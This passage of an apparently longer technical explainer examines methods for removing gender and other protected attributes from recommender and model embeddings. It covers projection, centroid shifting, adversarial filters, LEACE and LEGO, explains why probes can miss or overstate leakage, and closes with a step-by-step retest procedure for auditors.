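This guarantee covers the scores but not always the final list, because many systems leave out films the user has already seen. Suppose 60% of women and 20% of men have seen a film, and the system recommends it to everyone else. The film then appears in the lists of 40% of women and 80% of men. If there are as many women as men, someone who gets the recommendation has a 67% chance of being a man, although the system applies the same rule to everyone. Vassøy and colleagues saw this effect in synthetic data with a recommender that suggests the most popular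 unseen films. Films that one group preferred appeared more often in the other group's lists.

Recommendations can be independent of gender even when the vectors are not, so the converse of the guarantee is false. This happens if gender changes every film's score by the same amount, as in the earlier example of a gender direction, because the ranking then stays the same. An observer who saw the scores and not just the ranking could still tell the two groups apart.

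When Vassøy and colleagues trained recommenders on MovieLens-1M to hide gender and age, the AUC for predicting these attributes from lists of the top 40 films approached 0.5, while the AUC for predicting them from the vectors was still about 0.6. Lists from unmodified recommenders did not hide the attributes in this way. In synthetic data, the AUC for those lists rose almost linearly with the AUC for the vectors.

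An AUC of 0.5 for the lists may partly reflect weak classifiers. In small trials where the correct method would have reached about 0.6, Vassøy and colleagues' neural networks often did no better than guessing once the lists had ten or more films and some added noise. Men's and women's recommendations could also differ below fortieth place, since nobody examined those ranks.

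## Removing an attribute and testing again

A company that finds gender in its user vectors can try to remove it and then run the probe again. If the new score matches the baseline, the information may be gone, or it may remain in a form that the probe can't detect. Telling these apart is harder than finding the leak, because many removal methods destroy the pattern that common probes rely on.

### Projection

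The simplest method deletes one direction from every vector:

u′ = u − (u · b) b

Here b is a direction of length 1 that separates men from women, and u · b is the user's position along it. In the earlier example with two numbers per vector, women averaged (0.5, 0.2) and men averaged (−0.1, −0.6). If b is the difference between these averages, (0.6, 0.8), the women's average lies at 0.46 along b and the men's at −0.54. The formula moves both averages to (0.22, −0.17).

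Guo and colleagues instead took b from the boundary of a linear classifier and repeated the process ten times. One projection is often not enough with this b, because it usually points in a different direction from the difference between the averages. In the earlier example with a gap of 1 on both coordinates and standard deviations of 1 and 4, one projection lowers a new probe's accuracy from 70% to 55%, and most of the gap on the noisier coordinate remains.

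Finding b requires some users whose gender is known, but applying the formula to a user doesn't require that user's gender. A company can therefore apply it to people who never disclosed theirs.

### Shifting the averages together

For attributes with many values, Guo and colleagues calculate the average vector (the centroid) of each group and move all the groups to a common centre:

u′ = u + μ − μⱼ

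Here μⱼ is the centroid of the user's group, and μ is the average of all the centroids. Every member of a group moves by the same amount, so differences within the group stay the same.

This method needs the gender label of every user it is applied to. A company could guess the missing labels with a probe, but if the probe is 73% accurate, the company would shift the embeddings of about a quarter of those users in the wrong direction.

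A third method closes the gap during training, by adding a penalty to the recommender's ordinary loss L:

L′ = L + σ ‖average vector of men − average vector of women‖

A larger σ makes the training program give up more accuracy on ratings to bring the averages together.

### Training against an adversary

Bose and Hamilton don't specify which difference to remove. They pass each user's vector u through a filter, a small neural network, and train a second network, the discriminator, to predict gender from the result. With several protected attributes, each has its own filter and discriminator, and the final vector z is the average of the filters' outputs. In simplified form, the loss for one link is

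L = L_link + λ Σ log D_k(z, a_k)

L_link is the ordinary link prediction loss, and D_k(z, a_k) is the probability that discriminator k assigns to the user's true value of attribute k. If the gender discriminator assigns the true value a probability of 0.9, the logarithm is −0.11, and at 0.5 it is −0.69, so the filter can lower the loss by reducing this probability. Training alternates between five updates of the discriminator and one update of the main model.

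Under Bose and Hamilton's theorem, I(z; a) tends to zero as λ goes to infinity if the networks have enough capacity and the discriminator reaches its best possible performance against each version of the filter. Neither condition is easy to check, and five discriminator updates may fall well short of that performance. With an infinite λ, the filter could also give every user the same vector, which would be useless. Their experiments used λ = 1,000 by default.

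### Scores after removal, and what they cost

The table gives the main results for all four methods. "Error" is the rating error in stars, and Hits@10 is the share of held-out links for which the right answer ranked in the top ten.

| Method | Attribute | Before | After | Guessing | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | Gender | 73% | 54% | 50% | Error 0.88 → 0.93 |
| Projection | Age, two groups | 72% | 62% | 50% | Error 0.88 → 1.01 |
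| Penalty, σ = 150 | Gender | 73% | 58% | 50% | Error 0.88 → 0.96 |
| Adversarial filters | Gender (AUC) | 0.712 | 0.511 | 0.5 | Error 0.865 → 1.01 |
| Centroid shifting | Conference (KG20C) | 55% | 10% | 13% | Hits@10 0.29 → 0.21 |
| Penalty, many groups | Conference (KG20C) | 55% | 14% | 13% | Hits@10 0.29 → 0.15 |
| Adversarial filters | Freebase labels (AUC) | 0.97–0.99 | 0.77–0.81 | 0.5 | Mean rank 285 → 542 |

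Untrained vectors gave a rating error of 1.26. Projecting out gender undid about an eighth of training's improvement over that baseline, and projecting out age undid about a third. Despite this larger loss of accuracy, age remained easier to predict than gender.

The penalty did worse than projection on both measures. Gender accuracy was 66%, 62% and 58% at σ = 50, 100 and 150, and the error stayed at 0.96.

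The adversarial result for gender comes from a model that was also hiding age and occupation, which partly explains its large increase in error. Bose and Hamilton describe that increase as roughly 10%, but a rise from 0.865 to 1.01 is 17%. For an adversary trained against gender alone, Guo and colleagues list an error of 0.92 and a gender score of 0.53, apparently an AUC. This adversary hides gender about as well as projection does and increases the error by about as much.

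On Freebase, the labels were still easy to predict after removal. When a separate model was trained to hide each label, the AUCs were 0.81 to 0.82 and the mean rank was 320. Hiding all three labels at once lowered the AUCs only slightly further but raised the mean rank to 542. Labels so closely tied to the links are hard to remove without making link prediction worse.

The measured loss of utility also depends on the metric. On KG20C, the many-group penalty roughly halved Hits@10 but improved the average rank of the right answer from 1,370 to 972. A reader who saw only the average rank could have concluded that the removal did not hurt the model's predictions.

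### A new classifier may succeed where the adversary failed

During adversarial training, the discriminator's score is a poor measure of how much information about the attribute remains in the vectors, because the vectors keep changing as the discriminator learns. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed this with text classifiers in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. Their discriminator's accuracy fell to chance during training, but a new classifier trained on the finished vectors still predicted the writers' demographics well above chance.

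Bose and Hamilton trained a new classifier for their retest, so their score of 0.511 is more reliable than a discriminator's score. But the new classifier had the same design as the discriminator, so it may have missed the same leakage.

In Bose and Hamilton's experiments, training against age alone also lowered the AUC for gender to 0.541, and training against occupation alone lowered it to 0.551. They attribute such effects to correlations between the attributes, but in newer experiments on the same dataset, removing one attribute barely affected gender. Accuracy in predicting gender fell from 71.3% to 70.7% when Yu and colleagues removed occupation from LightGCN's vectors, and from 69.8% to 69.3% when Escobedo and colleagues removed age from MultVAE's vectors. Bose and Hamilton's filters may have discarded a lot of information of every kind, or their nine-layer probe may have worked poorly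 on the filtered vectors.

Adversarial training also gives inconsistent results across datasets. After Li and colleagues applied a version of it to NMF on MovieLens-1M, a new network predicted gender with 53% accuracy. In their other five combinations of recommender and dataset, accuracy was between 60% and 71%. For NMF on MovieLens-100K, it rose from 66% before the training to 71% after.

### What equal averages guarantee

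Projection, centroid shifting and the training penalty all aim to give men and women the same average vector. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than is possible by ignoring the vectors if and only if every group has the same average vector. This holds for any convex loss function, such as the one used to train logistic regression.

The proof in one direction is short. A linear classifier's output is a weighted sum of the vector's numbers, so if men and women have the same average vector, they also get the same average output. With a convex loss, replacing each person's output with their group's average never raises the average loss. Since the two groups' averages are equal, giving everyone that same output has an average loss no higher than the classifier's.

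A single projection along the difference between the averages is therefore enough to defeat linear probes for gender. The ten rounds in *EXTRACT* removed up to ten directions and still left 54%, so they may have removed more than necessary. In a similar comparison on the language model BERT, 20 rounds of repeated projection removed 360 dimensions to hide 18 part-of-speech tags and still left the tags partly predictable, while LEACE removed 17.

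LEACE picks the edit that equalises the averages and changes the vectors least:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − E[x])

W rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, P projects onto the directions that separate the groups after rescaling, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 4, the mean squared change is 9.0 for an ordinary projection along the difference between averages and 2.4 for LEACE. The change is smaller with LEACE because it measures each user's position mostly from the less noisy coordinate.

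Belrose and colleagues tested the method on BERT vectors of short biographies labelled with gender and profession. Logistic regression could no longer predict gender better than chance, and accuracy on profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The profession classifier's accuracy gap between genders fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose again to 0.158 when they retrained the classifier on the edited vectors. A team that receives "cleaned" vectors will normally train its own model on them, and much of the unequal treatment may then return.

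The guarantee covers only the users whose data determined the edit. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, point out that a linear probe scores at chance on those users by construction, so its score is not evidence about other users. For new users, the averages will differ slightly, and the difference is larger when the vectors are long and the edit was based on few users.

### Equal averages with different spreads

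Suppose men and women both average 0 on some coordinate, but the standard deviation is 1 for women and 2 for men. Logistic regression on that coordinate does no better than chance, because the averages are equal. A rule based on distance from the average, which guesses "woman" within 1.36 of 0 and "man" beyond that, is right for 83% of women and 50% of men, or 66% overall when the groups are equally large.

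With ten independent coordinates like this one, the same approach is 93% accurate. The rule adds up the squares of the ten coordinates and guesses "man" if the total is above 18.5. A small neural network or a set of boosted trees could learn a similar rule.

Even a single cutoff can beat chance here, since guessing "man" above 1.36 and "woman" otherwise is right for 58% of people. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns convex losses and accuracy isn't a convex loss. But ordinary training would not find that cutoff, so an auditor who relies on logistic regression would report 50% accuracy.

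In real recommenders, user vectors could plausibly be more spread out for one group than for another. Vectors based on few ratings vary more than those based on many, and women in MovieLens-1M rate fewer films on average than men. Matching the groups' average vectors does not remove this difference in spread.

A researcher could next match the spreads, then the correlations between coordinates, and so on. Belrose and colleagues doubt that this leads to a general solution. They note that methods designed to defeat one kind of nonlinear classifier tend to fail against others. They conjecture that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, no practical edit can both stop every nonlinear attacker and preserve the useful content.

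### How removal can add information

Projection can't increase leakage, because the new vector depends only on the old one. By the data processing inequality, which also limits training, I(u′; a) ≤ I(u; a). This bound doesn't apply to centroid shifting, because there the new vector also depends on the user's own label.

Centroid shifting can make gender easier to recover. In a made-up example, one coordinate is 1 for people who like romance films and 0 for everyone else. Women average 0.6 on it and men 0.4, so centroid shifting subtracts 0.1 from every woman's value and adds 0.1 to every man's. Both groups now average 0.5, but every woman is at 0.9 or −0.1 and every man is at 1.1 or 0.1, so a classifier can identify gender from this coordinate alone.

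| Users | Share of their gender | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who like romance | 60% | 1 | 0.9 |
| Women who don't | 40% | 0 | −0.1 |
| Men who like romance | 40% | 1 | 1.1 |
| Men who don't | 60% | 0 | 0.1 |

Before the shift, the best guess from this coordinate was right for 60% of people. Afterwards, both genders average 0.5, and logistic regression can't predict gender from the coordinate. But a decision tree with cutoffs at 0, 0.5 and 1 is right for everyone, because the shift has given the two genders different values. Real coordinates take many more values, which makes the separation less clean, but the shift still reveals gender in the same way.

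Something similar probably explains the jump to 99.97% for boosted trees, mentioned earlier, in the reproducibility study by Li and colleagues. All their methods use gender labels. Two of them edit the vectors after the recommender is trained. One tries to make individual users of different genders hard to tell apart, and the other brings the two groups' distributions together. They compared these with adversarial training and with retraining the recommender from scratch under a penalty on the difference between groups. The table gives the accuracy of gender predictions on MovieLens-1M with NMF, and the share of users whose held-out film ranked in the top ten of 100 candidates.

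| Method | Neural network | Boosted trees | Film in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 75.7% | 71.7% | 69.9% |
| Matching individual users | 59.8% | 99.97% | 62.2% |
| Matching distributions | 42.3% | 48.4% | 68.1% |
| Retraining with a penalty | 52.2% | 50.9% | 69.8% |
| Adversarial training | 53.0% | 51.6% | 69.8% |

The jump came from matching individual users, which also made the recommendations worse. The two probes differed even more on MovieLens-100K, where the network's AUC fell to 0.498, almost exactly chance, while the trees' rose to 0.9997. The trees scored higher after this method than before it in all six combinations of recommender and dataset.

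Li and colleagues don't explain the result, but the edit itself most likely encoded each user's label in their vector. The original vectors came from ratings alone, and no probe of such vectors has come close to 99.97%.

Retraining did best overall, with both probes performing near chance and almost no loss of accuracy. It took about an hour on this dataset, compared with 27 seconds for matching distributions.

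### Scores below chance

After distribution matching, the neural network had an accuracy of 42.3% and an AUC of 0.385, both worse than the 50% and 0.5 expected from guessing. Centroid shifting on KG20C similarly gave 10% accuracy, below the baseline of 13%.

A low score can come from testing on the same users whose data determined the edit, rather than from especially thorough removal. Suppose the edit makes the averages of men and women exactly equal over all users, and 80% of those users then go into the training group. By luck, the women in that group will average slightly higher than the men on some coordinates. Because the overall averages are equal, the women in the test group must average lower than the men on those coordinates, by four times as much. The probe learns the pattern from the training group and applies it to the test group, where the pattern is reversed, which lowers its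 score.

The effect can be large. With 1,709 women, 1,709 men and 32 independent coordinates, a classifier based on the averages would have an expected AUC of about 0.39, close to the network's 0.385. The match may be a coincidence, since a neural network doesn't rely only on averages.

A score this far below chance is still a leak, because an attacker who knew how the edit worked could reverse the probe's answers and raise the AUC from 0.385 to 0.615.

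### Removing several attributes at once

Escobedo and colleagues trained MultVAE against two adversaries, one for gender and one for age in years. On MovieLens-1M, balanced accuracy for gender fell from 69.8% to 57.1%, but varied by nearly 6 points between test groups. The average error in predicted age rose from 14.5 to 16.9. These figures appear to be percentages of a 60-year scale. If so, the error rose from 8.7 to 10.1 years, about the same as always guessing the median age of 25. The main measure of ranking quality fell by 2.4%.

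On the music dataset, the accuracy of predicting gender fell from 67.0% to 52.8%, while the error in predicted age hardly changed. Escobedo and colleagues suggest that listening habits may have had little to do with users' declared ages to begin with.

Yu and colleagues designed *LEGO* for companies whose list of protected attributes keeps changing. It works in two steps. For each attribute t, it starts from the trained vectors U₀ and looks for a nearby set with as little information about that attribute as possible:

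minimise Î(U_t; A_t), subject to ‖U_t − U₀‖ ≤ ε

Î is a neural network's estimate of the mutual information, and ε limits how far the vectors may move. *LEGO* then blends the results:

U* = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + α_kU_k

This step changes only the weights, which are positive and add up to 1. If a company adds an attribute to the list, it has to compute one new set of vectors and a new blend.

Removing gender alone from the MovieLens-1M vectors lowered the balanced accuracy of predicting gender to between 47% and 53%, depending on the recommender. Removing gender, age and occupation together was less effective. Yu and colleagues report the average balanced accuracy over the three attributes, which would be 29.4% with guessing.

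| Recommender | Before | After | Film in top ten, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural collaborative filtering | 51.3% | 41.6% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| LightGCN | 48.3% | 39.0% | 9.1% | 8.8% |
| MultVAE | 49.4% | 39.6% | 9.2% | 9.1% |

Recommendation quality hardly dropped, but slightly more than half of the leakage above chance remained. Readers who assume a 50% baseline can easily miss this because 41.6% looks low.

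The blending step probably explains much of this. The vectors with occupation removed still contain gender, and those with gender removed may still contain occupation. If one set has no gap between men's and women's averages and another has the full gap, blending them equally leaves half the gap. In a separate test on LightGCN, gender prediction accuracy was 51.2% after removing gender alone and 55.1% after removing gender and occupation.

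*LEGO* also includes a theorem that limits how much more leakage the two steps can leave than a single joint optimisation would. The limit grows with the size of the whole table of vectors, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the leakage is small.

Yu and colleagues tested *LEGO* only with a neural network, which had been the strongest attacker in earlier work by some of the same researchers. But *LEGO* edits each user's vector using that user's own labels, as the failed method in the reproducibility study appears to do. Until someone tests *LEGO*'s vectors with boosted trees, its scores are best read as lower limits on how much information about the removed attribute remains.

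### Gender among people with the same taste

In the romance example, gender was easiest to read among people with the same taste. Among those who like romance, women are at 0.9 and men at 1.1, so a single cutoff separates them. He et al. prove a more general result. Suppose a vector linearly predicts a label that is related to gender, such as liking romance. If the averages of men and women are equal overall, they must differ among people who like romance, among people who don't, or both.

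They tested this on vectors computed from 19,237 chest X-rays and meant for detecting a collapsed lung. The attribute to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without, so the diagnosis alone predicts a tube with an AUC of about 0.89.

After LEACE, a classifier could still detect the tube among images with the same diagnosis. An attack on all the images together did worse than guessing from the diagnosis, so that test alone would have suggested that the vectors revealed nothing beyond the diagnosis. He and colleagues found the same pattern in photographs of faces, with four image models, when they hid one facial attribute and used another as the task.

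A probe run on all of a film recommender's users at once could therefore miss a leak that someone who also knows a user's favourite genre could exploit. He and colleagues propose a version of LEACE that equalises the averages within each task label. It preserves the link between the label and the attribute, so it suits a hospital that is willing to share the diagnosis and whatever can be inferred from it. It wouldn't satisfy a user who wants her gender to have no effect on her recommendations.

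### How to run the retest

The failures above suggest the following procedure for an auditor:

1. Divide the users into three groups before removing anything. Use one group to work out the edit, another to train the probes and the last to test them. He and colleagues separate their data in this way, so that the eraser never sees the attacker's examples.
2. Process the test users without their labels, as the company would have to do for people who never disclosed them. Projection, LEACE and a trained filter allow this. Centroid shifting doesn't, and neither does any method that optimises each user's vector against that user's own label.
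3. Train new probes from scratch on the finished vectors. They should include at least a linear classifier, a neural network and boosted trees, whichever of them did best before removal. Choose the strongest on separate validation users, then report its score on the test group.
4. Give balanced accuracy or AUC for each attribute separately, next to its baseline. A score well below the baseline calls for an investigation.
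5. Repeat the probes within groups of users who have similar tastes.
6. Measure the recommender with the same edited vectors, using more than one measure of accuracy, and give the results for men and women separately.
7. Remove a random direction in the same way and measure the cost again. Belrose and colleagues used this control with language models to separate the effect of losing a concept from the effect of any edit.

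Vectors that will go to another team need one more test. The auditor trains a new model for that team's task and compares its results for men and women, because retraining can bring back unequal treatment, as it did in the biography experiment.

When the test group is small, a probe can score close to chance even though the embeddings still leak the attribute. A probe that scores 51% on 684 people, half of them women, could have a true accuracy of up to about 55%. On a service with ten million users, an attacker with 55% accuracy would guess the gender of half a million more people correctly than by tossing a coin.
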